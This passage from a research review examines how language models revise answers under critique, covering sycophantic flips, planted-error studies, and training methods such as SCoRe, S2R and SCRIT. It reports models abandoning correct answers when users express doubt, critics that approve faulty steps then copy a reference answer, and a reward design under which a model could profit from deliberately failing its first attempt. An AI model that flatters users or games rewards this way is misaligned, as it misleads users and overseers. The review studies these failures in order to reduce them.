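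The calculation assumes that the model changed wrong answers as often as right ones. The published rates can't confirm this because they leave out changes from one wrong answer to another.

The experiment also has a more basic limit as a test of locating errors. The message asked the model to find where its reasoning had gone wrong, but Qwen3's chat format removes the reasoning from earlier turns. The model could see the molecule it had proposed but none of the steps that led to it. It could still have compared the molecule with the starting materials or derived the product again. But the experiment tested its response to a verdict on an answer without the reasoning behind it, and the model might have located more errors in a derivation it could read.

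A model can also write "wait" or "let me reconsider" without having found anything. The message "incorrect" made such phrases at least eight times as frequent as in an unprompted attempt, yet it caused the largest losses. Qwen3-8B used such phrases in every solution before training, but in only 13% to 15% of solutions after training on Kimi K3's explanations, 11% of which contained one. Kimi K3 may have used few of these phrases because it already knew the product and had little to reconsider, or because its instructions asked for a concise explanation under fixed headings. Aneesh and colleagues did not separate these two possible causes.

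Another way to detect compliance is to change only the verdict in a critique. *Epistemic Regret Minimization* (2026) reports such a comparison on GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-5.2. When critiques of a correct answer's reasoning included the cue "you previously evaluated incorrectly," they led to wrong revisions, but without the cue they led to none. Even the question "Are you sure?" led GPT-5.2 to abandon 4 of its 20 right answers, though this is a small sample.

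A model that corrects an error normally has to redo some of the work, so *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) records whether each reply contains a visible recalculation. Claude Haiku 4.5 often changed its answer without one. Whether it abandoned more right or wrong answers depended on one line of the prompt. It abandoned right answers more often than wrong ones, by 16.5 percentage points, when the user stated an opinion, but wrong answers more often, by 17.5 points, when the user only expressed doubt.

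Recalculating does not guarantee a correct final answer either. In over 98% of replies that started over, every written step was correct, and the wrong values appeared in the final answers.

The best way to test whether a model uses feedback about a specific error is to vary which error the feedback addresses. *Simulating Students or Sycophantic Problem Solving?* (2026), a study of language models that play students with a particular misconception, compares feedback that fits the misconception with feedback that does not. A model that uses the feedback should switch to the right answer mainly when the feedback fits, while a compliant model will switch in both cases. A table of accuracy would count any switch to the right answer as a rescue, but the study separates "correct flips," in which the reply explains the correction or acknowledges the misconception, from "sycophantic flips," which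 give the right answer without engaging with the feedback.

### The same error, attributed to the model or to someone else

A chat model reads a conversation as a series of labelled messages, some from the user and some from itself. A critic prompt can therefore change whose error the model appears to be correcting, even if it reveals nothing about the answer.

*Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) tested this by placing identical errors either in the user's message or in the model's own reply. In one of the simplest cases, the question is 1 + 1 and the answer given is 3. The model replies that this answer is wrong when it appears in the user's message, but may end its turn without correcting it when it appears at the start of the model's own reply.

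Tsui calls the difference the *self-correction blind spot* and defines it as

1 − (accuracy when the error is the model's own) / (accuracy when the error is the user's).

If a model reaches the right answer after 80% of the user's errors but only 20% of its own, its blind spot is 1 − 0.2/0.8 = 75%. The average blind spot across 14 models without special training in long reasoning was 64.5%. These models could often correct the same errors when the errors appeared to be the user's, so lack of knowledge cannot explain the difference.

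Adding "Wait" after the error reduced the average blind spot by 89.3%. With its reasoning mode off, Qwen3-32B rose from 4.5% accuracy to 79.3%, not far below the 89.4% it reached with reasoning on. "Wait" reveals neither the answer nor the location of the error, but it keeps the model writing where it might have stopped, and in ordinary text the word often comes before a change of mind.

Every problem in the benchmark contains an error, so there are no right answers that "Wait" could lead a model to change, and the 89.3% does not measure the retention rate.

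Tsui attributes the blind spot to training data. In several standard fine-tuning datasets, the typical example contains no words such as "wait" or "hold on." In two datasets written by reasoning models, the typical example contains 30 such words in one and 170 in the other. Fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 examples written by reasoning models reduced its blind spot by 76.0%. Reasoning models themselves had little or no blind spot.

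The effect was much weaker on errors that models had made naturally. When Tsui presented these as a user's errors, the models corrected only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. Tsui treats this as a minimum for the share of errors that the models knew enough to catch. Some of these corrections may be due to chance, though, since the chemistry model's fresh attempts corrected 17% of its wrong answers.

In *The Self-Correction Illusion*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) varied the apparent source of an error more widely. They planted a false statement, such as 5 × 16 = 96, in a model's reasoning and kept only the problems on which the model carried on without correcting it. They then asked the model to check its reasoning and name any wrong intermediate result. In the baseline condition, the false statement appeared only in the model's reasoning. In the other conditions, it was also repeated word for word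 as a message from the user, the output of a calculator or an entry in the system's memory. One version of the user's message began with "Wait."

The experiment covered nine models on arithmetic and logic, in 12 combinations of model and task with 30 problems each. In 10 of the 12, at least one change in the source of the false statement significantly increased how often the model explicitly rejected it, and nine of these results remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons. GPT-4o rejected the false statement in 40% of arithmetic problems at baseline and in 90% when it came from the user. In the other two combinations, the model already rejected most of the errors at baseline.

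A model can reject the error and still get the problem wrong. For two models, Chen and colleagues also scored the final answers to the arithmetic problems. The figures are percentages.

| Where the error appeared again | Qwen2.5-72B rejected it | Qwen2.5-72B's final answer right | Llama-3.3-70B rejected it | Llama-3.3-70B's final answer right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 16.7 | 76.7 | 0.0 | 70.0 |
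| User's message, after "Wait" | 40.0 | 80.0 | 56.7 | 73.3 |
| User's message | 43.3 | 86.7 | 60.0 | 80.0 |
| Calculator output | 43.3 | 76.7 | 3.3 | 86.7 |
| System memory | 70.0 | 80.0 | 86.7 | 56.7 |

At baseline, Llama-3.3-70B never rejected the error but still answered 70% of the problems correctly, so it must often have recalculated without comment. When the error was moved to memory, the model rejected it in 86.7% of cases but got fewer final answers right. None of the differences in final accuracy was statistically significant, and with 30 problems only a large difference would have been. The source of an error clearly affects whether a model explicitly rejects it, but these results give little reason to think it affects whether the model solves the problem.

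Repeating the error also hints at where it is. To check for this, Chen and colleagues repeated the statement inside Qwen2.5-72B's own reasoning, and the model rejected it in only 23.3% of cases, compared with 70.0% when it came from memory. So the hint alone does not explain the increase. But they never repeated a true statement in this way, so a model that disputes any statement repeated to it during an audit would have scored just as well.

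Chen and colleagues conclude that the source of the error matters more than the word "Wait," which did not help when they added it to the user's message. Tsui put the word in the model's own reply, where it interrupts the model's text, so the two findings do not conflict. Tsui also found a direction in the internal activations of two small models that distinguishes the user's errors from the model's own. Pushing the activations along this direction increased self-correction, but "Wait" barely moved them along it, so adding "Wait" and pushing the activations seem to work mostly through different mechanisms.

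The source can also affect whether a model accepts a false statement. On problems that Qwen2.5-72B had originally solved, it adopted a planted error about 83% of the time when the error appeared in its own reasoning, but at most 3.3% of the time when it came from any outside source. This result is hard to reconcile with the model's 76.7% baseline accuracy in the table, unless differences between the prompts explain it. When the error was presented as a memory, adding one sentence telling the model to treat the memory as true and not to verify it raised adoption from 3.3% to 70%.

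### Planted errors without a critic prompt

*Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (Silver, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tests what seven models do when nobody asks them to check their work. Each model wrote the first 100 tokens (word fragments) of a solution. Another model then introduced an error, such as by moving a decimal point or changing "60% of $5" to "60% more than $5," and the first model continued from there as if it had written the error itself.

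On GSM8K, Llama 3.3 70B solved 96.4% of the problems when no error was planted in its solution and 43.1% when one was. Gemma 2 27B fell from 90.8% to 12.1%, while DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, fell only from 96.4% to 89.3%. Large models without special reasoning training recovered from many errors without prompting, which looks more encouraging than Tsui's results. The position of the error may explain part of the difference. Silver and colleagues planted theirs early, with most of the solution still to write, whereas a model that has stated its final answer may stop there.

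Recovery also depended on the style of the text. QwQ 32B Preview, another reasoning model, solved 66.4% of the problems when it continued its own altered text but only 24.0% when it continued text by a different model. Its checking seems to have depended on starting in the style in which it had learned to check.

In *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) examined where in a response reasoning models recover from an error. These models write a long working section and then a separate final answer. Phan and colleagues began the working section with an arithmetic error, such as 3 + 4 = 6, and scored the two parts separately. In three smaller models trained on DeepSeek-R1's output, the working section ended with a wrong result but the final answer was right in 55% to 78% of GSM8K problems. In one example, the working section ended with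 $20, but the final answer was $18, which was correct. Fewer than 6% of cases contained an explicit correction. Qwen3-4B explicitly corrected itself much more often, in 42.7% of GSM8K problems and 81.9% of problems from MATH, which are harder.

Phan and colleagues call this "hidden" self-correction and argue that the models detect the error internally. They repeated the test on new problems to check that the models were not just recalling published answers. They also hid the question from the models in one test and required the final answer to begin "Based on my thinking above" in another. The pattern persisted each time. But these controls do not rule out that the models solved the problem again, because the working section may restate enough of it for them to recalculate the answer.

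Stronger evidence comes from the models' activations. Phan and colleagues averaged the difference in activations between runs with and without a planted error, then added it to the activations as the models worked. Qwen3-4B's accuracy on problems with planted errors rose from 77% to nearly 90%, and subtracting the difference lowered it to just over 50%. The models also became better at finding the wrong step in other people's solutions, by about five points on one benchmark. Gains on ordinary problems were small or doubtful. Qwen3-4B gained 5.2 points on GSM8K, but its starting accuracy was 57.7%, far below the 96.0% it had scored on the unaltered GSM8K problems in an earlier test in the same paper.

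A planted error may be unusually easy to recover from, because the model would not normally have made it and would probably get that step right if it recalculated. A natural error comes from the model's own way of solving the problem, so recalculating may well repeat it. When Phan and colleagues left the GSM8K problems unaltered, the four models rarely reached a wrong result in their working sections, and when they did, the final answer was right only about 5% to 11% of the time.

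## Training a model to revise under a neutral prompt: SCoRe

A model that solves a problem again tends to repeat its own errors, and few prompts have changed that. Training might change it without adding information to the prompt. In *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) introduced SCoRe, a method that keeps the instruction short and uninformative and uses the answer key only to calculate rewards. They applied it to two of Google's Gemini models, 1.5 Flash for mathematics and 1.0 Pro for code.

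After each first solution, the model receives a message that begins "There might be an error in the solution above" and gives a misunderstanding of the question as the possible cause. An instruction follows to "correct the error, if any, and rewrite the solution." The message is the same for right and wrong solutions, so it doesn't reveal whether the solution is wrong, where any error is, or what the correct answer is.

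The prompt's tone still invites doubt. Before training, when Gemini 1.5 Flash was asked with this prompt to revise its answers to 500 MATH test problems, it changed 79 right answers to wrong ones and corrected 23 wrong ones, so its accuracy fell from 52.6% to 41.4%.

The message also tells the model to output only the new solution, so there is no written critique, and any correction has to be inferred by comparing the two solutions. In one published example, *n* leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 7, and the task is to find the remainder of (*n* + 2)(*n* + 4)(*n* + 6). The trained model first reduced the product correctly to 4 × 6 × 8 = 192 but gave the remainder as 1. In its second attempt, it kept the same set-up, replaced 8 with its remainder of 1 before multiplying, and correctly got a remainder of 3 from 24. It looks as if the model located its error, although a fresh attempt could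 have produced the same text.

### Why examples of good corrections were not enough

The obvious way to teach correction is supervised fine-tuning on examples of it. Kumar and colleagues built such examples from Gemini 1.5 Flash's own responses in two ways. For STaR, they had the model answer and then revise, fine-tuned it only on the cases in which a wrong answer became right, and ran this process three times. For Pair-SFT, they paired wrong solutions with right ones, as if the second were a revision of the first. They also made a version of each dataset that added examples in which both attempts were right.

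These are the results on MATH in percentages, with retention and rescue calculated from the published shares of problems that changed in each direction:

| Training | First attempt | Second attempt | Retention | Rescue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6 | 41.4 | 70.0 | 9.7 |
| STaR | 55.4 | 41.2 | 64.6 | 12.1 |
| STaR, with right-to-right examples | 53.6 | 54.0 | 95.9 | 5.6 |
| Pair-SFT | 52.4 | 54.2 | 93.1 | 11.3 |
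| Pair-SFT, with right-to-right examples | 55.0 | 55.0 | 100.0 | 0.0 |

Every STaR example began with a wrong answer, so the model never saw a case in which it should leave an answer alone, and after training it changed more right answers to wrong ones than before. Training only on examples that began with wrong answers had also taught the Llama 2 model to swap yes and no on BoolQ. Adding examples that began and ended with a right answer prevented most of the changes from right to wrong, but it also halved the rate at which STaR corrected wrong answers and left Pair-SFT correcting none.

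Kumar and colleagues identify two causes. One is *distribution shift*. The training data contains errors the model made before training, but the trained model makes different ones. To test this, they had a Pair-SFT model revise both the original model's first attempts and its own. As training went on, it corrected more of the original model's errors, even on new problems, but fewer of its own. Similarly, in the code experiments, Pair-SFT raised the share of another model's faulty programs that Gemini could repair from 47.3% to 59.8%, but when the trained model revised its own programs, its accuracy fell from 56.1% to 54.3%.

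The other cause is *behaviour collapse*, in which the model learns to change almost nothing in its second attempt. Kumar and colleagues measured how much the text differed between the two attempts and found that the fine-tuned models often made no edits.

Reinforcement learning deals with distribution shift because the model practises on its current errors, but it doesn't prevent collapse. When Kumar and colleagues rewarded only the second attempt, accuracy rose on both attempts, but the gap between them did not grow. A model can earn that reward by correcting a wrong answer, or by getting the answer right first and repeating it. Both strategies can earn full reward on the training problems, but only learning to correct helps when the model gets a new problem wrong.

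Fine-tuning may still work in some settings. *Self-Taught Self-Correction for Small Language Models* (2025) reports that two small models learned to correct themselves from their own generations, and that their first answers also improved. The experiment covered only one question-answering task.

### The two stages and the bonus

SCoRe's first stage makes repetition unprofitable. It rewards only the second attempt and penalises the model if its first attempts drift from those of the original model. The penalty uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities has moved from another. Write *r*₁ and *r*₂ for the two attempts' rewards, each 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Apart from a small general penalty, the first stage maximises the average of

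*r*₂ − *β* × (KL divergence of the first attempt from the original model),

with *β* set to 0.1 for mathematics and 0.25 for code. Since the first attempt can barely improve, the model has to earn its reward by revising.

The second stage loosens this constraint and rewards both attempts. The first earns *r*₁, and the second earns

*r*₂ + *α*(*r*₂ − *r*₁), with *α* = 10.

Suppose the model is working on the coat problem, where the right answer is $75.

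| First answer | Second answer | Reward for the first | Reward for the second |
|---|---|---|---|
| $80 | $75 | 0 | 1 + 10 = 11 |
| $75 | $75 | 1 | 1 |
| $80 | $80 | 0 | 0 |
| $75 | $80 | 1 | 0 − 10 = −10 |

A model that abandons $75 because the message mentions a possible error therefore loses ten points.

The table also seems to reward deliberate failure, since failing first and then succeeding earns 11 in total, whereas being right twice earns 2. Kumar and colleagues avoid this by crediting each attempt only with its own reward, so a wrong first attempt earns nothing even if the second attempt corrects it. If the first attempt were also credited with 80% of the second's reward, it would earn 8.8 for failing before a success and 1.8 for being right before a success, and training would encourage the model to get the first attempt wrong.

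Cho, Kang and colleagues (2025) warn about this kind of cheating when a reward depends only on the difference between attempts (*Self-Correcting Code Generation Using Small Language Models*). Abbasloo and Cheng (2026) observed it while developing a related method (*Benchmarks Don't Talk Back*).

The bonus does not change which revision is best, but it gives the second attempt eleven times as much weight against the first attempt's reward and the KL penalty. When the model revises, *r*₁ is already fixed, and the second reward is 11*r*₂ − 10*r*₁. A right final answer therefore scores 11 points more than a wrong one, whether or not the first answer was right. Without the bonus, the difference would be 1 point.

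The bonus had a modest measured effect. Without it, second-attempt accuracy on MATH was 62.6% instead of 64.4%, a difference of nine problems. Skipping the first stage lowered accuracy to 61.4%, and replacing reinforcement learning with STaR in the second stage lowered it to 58.4%.

### Fewer spoiled answers in mathematics, more rescues in code

Kumar and colleagues trained the model on one set of programming problems, MBPP, and tested it on another, HumanEval, which has 164 problems. All figures below are percentages. The Self-Refine rows show the effect of prompting without any training.

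| Task and method | First attempt | Second attempt | Retention | Rescue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, no training | 52.6 | 41.4 | 70.0 | 9.7 |
| MATH, Self-Refine | 52.8 | 51.8 | 92.0 | 6.8 |
| MATH, Pair-SFT | 52.4 | 54.2 | 93.1 | 11.3 |
| MATH, SCoRe | 60.0 | 64.4 | 97.7 | 14.5 |
| HumanEval, no training | 53.7 | 56.7 | 90.9 | 17.1 |
| HumanEval, Self-Refine | 53.7 | 52.5 | 79.5 | 21.1 |
| HumanEval, Pair-SFT | 56.1 | 54.3 | 89.1 | 9.7 |
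| HumanEval, SCoRe | 52.4 | 64.6 | 94.2 | 32.1 |

Revising lowered accuracy on MATH by 11.2 points before SCoRe training and raised it by 4.4 points afterward, an improvement of 15.6 points. Most of the improvement came from the model keeping right answers. The number of right answers it changed to wrong ones fell from 79 to 7, which accounts for 14.4 points, while the number of wrong answers it corrected rose only from 23 to 29, which accounts for the other 1.2. The share of wrong answers it corrected rose by more than that count suggests, because the trained model made fewer errors on its first attempt.

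The code result is better evidence that the model learned to repair errors, since it fixed 25 of its 78 wrong programs and broke 5 of its 86 correct ones. However, its first attempts were slightly less accurate than before training. Kumar and colleagues compared SCoRe with ordinary single-attempt reinforcement learning only on MATH, so ordinary training might have achieved part of the code gain at the first attempt.

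On MATH, single-attempt training reached 61.8% accuracy with one call to the model. SCoRe needed two calls to reach 64.4%, and solved only 13 more of the 500 problems. A comparison with equal compute is more favourable to SCoRe. When 32 solutions were generated per problem, a majority vote over independent attempts raised accuracy by 7.4 points, while sampling 16 solutions, revising each once and voting raised it by 10.5 points.

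The trained model's accuracy rose slightly after the second attempt and then levelled off over ten attempts. If its retention and rescue rates had stayed constant, repeated revision would have brought accuracy towards 86%. The rates probably fall because the errors left after one revision are harder to fix. Kumar and colleagues also suspect that later responses become less like those the model was trained on.

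### Whether a reward can leak the answer

SCoRe avoids answer leakage as defined here because nothing the model reads comes from the answer key. Training uses the key to score a solution after the model has finished it, then adjusts the model's weights based on that score. No one who knows the answer writes a critique for the model to imitate, so the answer can't leak through wording, as it did in Renze and Guven's notes. The model also has the same information in training as in use.

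However, a reward does carry information about the answer. Over many attempts at the same problem, a model could learn that the coat costs $75 without learning anything about percentages. Such memorisation would raise its training reward but help little on new problems, so the results on MATH's test problems and on HumanEval are good evidence that memorisation isn't the main explanation.

Grading only the final answer is a bigger weakness. A solution with false steps that happens to end in $75 still gets full marks, so reinforcement learning can strengthen faulty reasoning along with sound reasoning. Accuracy on new problems doesn't measure how much of each the model learned. It is harder to pass HumanEval's tests by luck than to match a single number, which is another reason to trust the code result more.

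A prompt that omits the correct answer is not necessarily neutral, as STaR's one-sided selection of examples shows. SCoRe also trains on correct first attempts, so its revision prompt never becomes a reliable sign that the first attempt was wrong.

### S2R: checking before correcting

A model trained with SCoRe does not write out any checking it does. *S2R* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trains a model to write out its checks within a single response. The model solves the problem, verifies the solution, and stops if it concludes that the answer is correct. Otherwise, it tries again without needing a separate correction prompt.

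Training begins with supervised fine-tuning on 3,000 to 5,000 examples, each with one to four attempts. Ma and colleagues took the wrong attempts from the model they were training, to reduce the mismatch that had hurt Pair-SFT. They excluded these attempts from the text the model learns to reproduce, so it learns only the verifications, the final correct solution and when to stop.

GPT-4 wrote the verifications after seeing the problem and the proposed answer, but not the correct answer. Ma and colleagues then discarded any verification whose verdict disagreed with the answer key. A verification with poor reasoning could still pass this filter if its verdict happened to be right.

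Ma and colleagues compared two ways of checking an answer. Take the problem "27 increased by twice a number is 39" with the proposed answer 6. A model can solve the equation again and compare the results, or it can substitute 6 and confirm that 27 + 12 = 39. Qwen2.5-Math-7B judged 77.3% of all answers correctly by solving again, but only 61.6% by substitution and similar checks. However, those checks caught 68.0% of the wrong answers, compared with 56.7% for solving again. Ma and colleagues chose substitution and similar checks because a fresh solution tends to be influenced by the one before it.

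The second phase is reinforcement learning on about 10,000 problems. In one version, the reward is 1 if the last solution is right and −1 otherwise. In another, each solution and each verification gets its own reward of 1 or −1, so the model is also rewarded or penalized according to whether its verdicts match the answer key.

On MATH, the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B rose from 51.0% to 81.6% after fine-tuning and to 84.4% after reinforcement learning on the final answer. Little of this gain came from correcting errors. After fine-tuning, the model corrected 6.5% of its wrong first answers and spoiled 2.0% of its right ones. These rates and the final accuracy imply that about 82% of its first answers were already correct, so revision contributed nothing to the gain from fine-tuning. After reinforcement learning, the model corrected 13.6% of its wrong first answers and spoiled 1.0% of its right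 ones, and revision added about 1.5 points. Fine-tuning on the same number of long solutions by QwQ-32B-Preview reached 80.2%.

The fine-tuned model rejected about 17% of its right first answers, but it rarely changed a right answer to a wrong one. After rejecting a right answer, it usually solved the problem again and reached the same answer.

The model's skill at detecting errors did not clearly carry over from mathematics to other subjects. After reinforcement learning on mathematics, the share of wrong answers that the model recognised as wrong fell from 32.4% to 29.0% on FOLIO, a test of logical reasoning, and fell slightly on StrategyQA, a set of everyday questions that take several steps to answer. The training did raise the rescue rate on FOLIO, from 6.3% to 7.3%.

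### Later attempts to reproduce SCoRe

Other groups have had to write their own versions of SCoRe because the original code is not public. In *PAG*, Jiang, Xiong and colleagues (2025) trained two small models with their version and compared it with plain reinforcement learning over two attempts. On MATH, Qwen2.5-1.5B went from 61.9% on the first attempt to 63.9% on the second with SCoRe, and from 62.1% to 64.0% with the plain method. Llama3-8B went from 32.0% to 35.2% with SCoRe and from 33.3% to 35.4% with the plain method. Models trained with the plain method did collapse towards repeating their first answers. SCoRe partly prevented this, but that made no difference to final accuracy.

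Their own method, PAG, has the model verify its answer in a separate turn and revise only if it finds an error. PAG rewards the verdict as well as the solutions. Final accuracy was 65.2% for Qwen and 36.7% for Llama, a little over a percentage point higher than SCoRe in each case.

When Cho and colleagues used SCoRe to train Qwen2.5-1.5B to write code, the model's reward fell to zero during the first stage. They attribute this to how rarely the model revised its code. When its second program was wrong, it was nearly identical to the first in 93% of cases, compared with 32% for Gemini 1.5 Flash. If the two attempts are nearly the same, a penalty for changing the first also restrains the second. Training became stable when they removed the penalty or first taught the model to write two different programs, which supports their explanation and suggests that SCoRe needs a model that already revises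 to some extent.

Abbasloo and Cheng trained Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2 9B with SCoRe's message and the same bonus. Averaged over nine benchmarks, first-answer accuracy rose from 53.3% to 55.3% for Qwen and from 27.0% to 32.9% for Gemma. They then tested whether the models could tell a good objection to an answer from a bad one. SCoRe had not taught Qwen to do this. Every version of a model received the same first answer and the same counter-argument, written by Gemini 3.8 Flash. When the first answer was right and the argument wrong, the untrained Qwen model ended on the right answer 30.6% of the time and the SCoRe version 26.9%. Both versions accepted nearly every correct argument.

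This test is harder than what SCoRe was designed for, because SCoRe's message contains no argument. The Qwen run was also shorter, at 250 steps compared with Gemini's 3,000. Abbasloo and Cheng's own method trains on such arguments. The model writes an objection to its answer, judges whether the objection's answer is right, and answers again, with rewards for both the judgment and the answers. After this training, Qwen kept 78.0% of its right answers when given the same wrong arguments, but it accepted only 73.4% of the correct arguments.

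*MM-ReCoder* (2026) extends reinforcement learning for self-correction beyond text, to models that write code to redraw a chart from its image.

### Separate correction prompts for models that already check themselves

Reasoning models now do much of this checking before they answer, so a separate prompt adds less. On Tsui's planted errors, the single word "Wait" brought DeepSeek-V3 and Phi-4 within a point of their reasoning counterparts, which needed no such prompt.

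Models that check their answers more do not necessarily correct them more often. *First Try Matters* (2025) examined what eight reasoning models wrote after they first reached a candidate answer. Over 90% of their later reflections confirmed that answer, whether it was right or wrong, and usually fewer than 2% changed a wrong answer to a right one. The models also reflected more on easy problems than on hard ones. Asking a model to check again would probably produce another confirmation in most cases. These counts leave out any errors the models caught before reaching a first candidate answer, so they understate how much self-checking helps overall.

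A second look can still help when it gives the model a different task. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) found consistent gains from a second look on tasks where the model could check explicit constraints, review a complex chain of reasoning, or choose between competing strategies in a word game.

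## Writing critique data with the reference solution in view: SCRIT

SCoRe trains a model to revise solutions without written critiques, but training a critic usually starts with thousands of model-written critiques for it to imitate. A model that writes these critiques without the correct answer often approves wrong solutions, while one that has the answer can reject a wrong solution by comparing final answers, without reading the steps.

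*Enabling Scalable Oversight via Self-Evolving Critic* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduces SCRIT, a method in which the open-weight model Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct writes critiques while seeing a correct solution. Fine-tuning then teaches the same model to write such critiques without seeing one.

### Direct, bug-injection and contrastive critics

Tang and colleagues compared three kinds of critic. The *direct critic* receives only the problem and the solution under review, and judges each step. It often approved wrong steps, which they call "rubber-stamping". GPT-4 made the opposite mistake when it checked graph colourings, rejecting nearly all the correct ones.

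With the *bug-injection critic*, the model inserts an error into a correct solution, then critiques and corrects the result. This gives the critic a known error to describe, but the inserted errors were simple and repetitive, mostly arithmetic slips and confused variables.

The *contrastive critic* also receives a correct reference solution, and it works in four stages:

1. It analyses the reference, noting the key concepts, the critical steps and the likely pitfalls. On the coat problem, it might note that the second 25% applies to the raised price.
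2. It checks the solution under review step by step and stops at the first error.
3. It gives a verdict and the number of the first wrong step.
4. It writes a correction that keeps the original steps up to the error and redoes the rest.

This design assumes that different solutions to a problem usually rely on the same concepts, so a critic should be able to learn from the reference solution what to look for when judging another.

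Seven other models each attempted every problem, and the critic received as its reference one of the solutions whose final answer matched the key. When the solution under review was also correct, Tang and colleagues used a different correct solution as the reference. These pairs give the critic examples in which a different method is not an error. But the final answers agree in every such pair and disagree whenever the solution under review is wrong, so the critic can always reach the expected verdict by comparing them.

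The contrastive critic can also repeat mistakes in the reference answers. For example, it may reject a correct solution that disagrees with an incorrect reference. A specialised mathematics model, Qwen2.5-Math-72B-Instruct, produced the answers, and a second model scored its solutions to decide which answers to keep. When people checked 100 of the retained answers, about 85% were right. Tang and colleagues describe SCRIT as free of external supervision, but the critic's reference answers came from other models.

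### Approving every step and rejecting the answer

Having a reference did not guarantee that the critic used it to understand the solution. Tang and colleagues found critiques that approved all the intermediate steps and then suddenly claimed "the final step is incorrect" because the answers differed. On the coat problem, a critique of this kind would look like this:

> Step 1 correctly adds 25% of $80, giving $100. Step 2 correctly takes off 25%, or $20, giving $80. The final step is incorrect. The answer should be $75.

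The verdict and the final answer are both right, but the critique marks the step that contains the error as correct and does not explain how to get from $100 to $75.

If this critique goes into the training data, the model learns to produce the comments, the verdict and the correction from the problem and the wrong solution. Tang and colleagues leave out the analysis of the reference solution because the trained critic will not have a reference solution. The model would therefore learn to approve a false step and then reject the answer that follows from it.

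Nothing in the comments supports that rejection. Half of the training examples are critiques of correct solutions, which would contain the same run of approvals followed by an acceptance. The model could learn to guess the verdict from surface signs, such as how hard the problem looks. It could also solve the problem itself and compare answers, but then it would learn nothing from the critique about finding errors. If it can't solve the problem, it will probably invent an answer.

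### Whether a copied correction would pass the filter

To remove such critiques, Tang and colleagues added a step called *self-validation*. The direct critic receives the problem and the proposed correction, but not the reference solution. The critique stays in the training data only if the direct critic finds no error in the correction.

This works against the failure above because a correction must keep the original steps up to the error. A critic that objects only to the last line has to keep steps 1 and 2, so its correction raises the price to $100, takes off $20 to reach $80, and then gives the answer as $75. The direct critic can spot this contradiction without knowing the right answer. In one case Tang and colleagues describe, the contrastive critic had a reference but failed to identify step 12 as the first error in a solution to a trigonometric equation. Its correction ended in a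 conflicting answer, and self-validation rejected it.

A correction that copies the reference's working would be much more likely to pass the filter than one that copies only the final answer. "80 × 1.25 = 100, and 100 × 0.75 = 75" is a sound solution, so a competent checker should approve it. The direct critic judges only the problem and the correction, so it can't tell whether the correction kept the original steps or whether the critique explained the error.

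A manual check of another dataset suggests that a model can often repair a solution without correctly saying what was wrong with it. Zheng, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Critic-CoT*, kept a critique of a wrong solution only if the correction reached the right answer. They then read samples of the critiques that had passed. Of these, 14% on GSM8K and 15% on MATH had missed the first error or given the wrong reason for it. The corrections were flawless in 97% and 96% of cases.

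Another weakness of SCRIT's filter is that it relies on the same kind of direct critic that approved solutions too readily, which led Tang and colleagues to look for an alternative. The filter does reject some critiques, since only 51.4% of the solutions ended up with one that passed. But it never compares the correction's final answer with the reference answer, so a wrong correction can pass if it looks plausible.

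The pass rate also fell with difficulty, from 91.8% on GSM8K problems to 27.1% on olympiad problems. The filter therefore partly undoes the benefit of the reference on problems the critic can't solve, because the direct critic has to judge corrections to those problems without seeing the reference.

### What the trained critic gained

Tang and colleagues began with 452,000 problems and kept those for which the seven models had produced at least one right and one wrong solution. This gave them about 665,000 solutions, half of them right. After self-validation, 342,000 critiques remained. They trained on 170,000 of these, balanced between critiques of right and wrong solutions.

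They then tested the critic without a reference solution. In the main test, the model critiques a solution, writes a correction and scores a point if its final answer is right. On solutions that were all wrong, its accuracy rose from 39.7% to 50.0%. On a balanced mix of right and wrong solutions, it rose from 57.7% to 62.1%. On solutions that the original model had written itself, it rose from 61.7% to 62.9%. The average over the three settings rose from 53.0% to 58.3%, a relative gain of 10.0%.

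The large gain on wrong solutions may partly come from the model objecting more often. If the wrong solutions in the balanced set were as hard as those in the set of only wrong solutions, accuracy on the balanced set's correct solutions would have been 2 × 57.7 − 39.7 = 75.7% before training and 2 × 62.1 − 50.0 = 74.2% afterwards. The retention rate would then have fallen slightly while the rescue rate rose by ten points.

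The gain was only 1.2 points when the model corrected its own solutions, the setting closest to self-correction. Many of those solutions were already right, which left less room for improvement. The training data may also have limited the gain, because SCRIT trained the model on solutions from seven other models and none of its own. In the Gemini experiments, training on another model's errors had likewise helped Gemini correct those errors more than its own.

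A stricter test used solutions in which people had marked the first wrong step. The critic had to identify that step and correct it. Tang and colleagues added the second requirement after finding critiques that picked the right step without understanding the error. In one, the critic correctly objected to step 2 of a solution to a handshake problem but gave the answer as 22 instead of 12. The F1 score combines two rates and is high only if both are high, so a critic can't do well by rejecting everything. It rose from 37.8% to 45.0%.

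These results are good evidence that critiques written with the reference solution in view can teach a critic something it can use when it doesn't have the reference. The comparison between critics supports this because they all worked on the same problems and solutions. All figures are percentages.

| Training data | Right answer after critique | Error-identification F1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.0 | 37.8 |
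| Direct critic, where its scores levelled off | 55.1 | 38.7 |
| Bug-injection critic, 170,000 examples | 49.0 | Unstable |
| Contrastive critic, 10,000 examples | 56.8 | 40.2 |
| Contrastive critic, 10,000 examples, no self-validation | 56.0 | 37.2 |
| Contrastive critic, 170,000 examples | 58.3 | 45.1 |

The row without self-validation is the most relevant to leakage. Training on unfiltered contrastive critiques raised the share of right answers by three points but did not improve the model's ability to identify errors. This would be expected if many of the critiques had relied on comparison with the reference, although the 0.6-point difference from the untrained model is too small to show harm. If the experiment had measured only final answers, the filter would have looked almost unnecessary.

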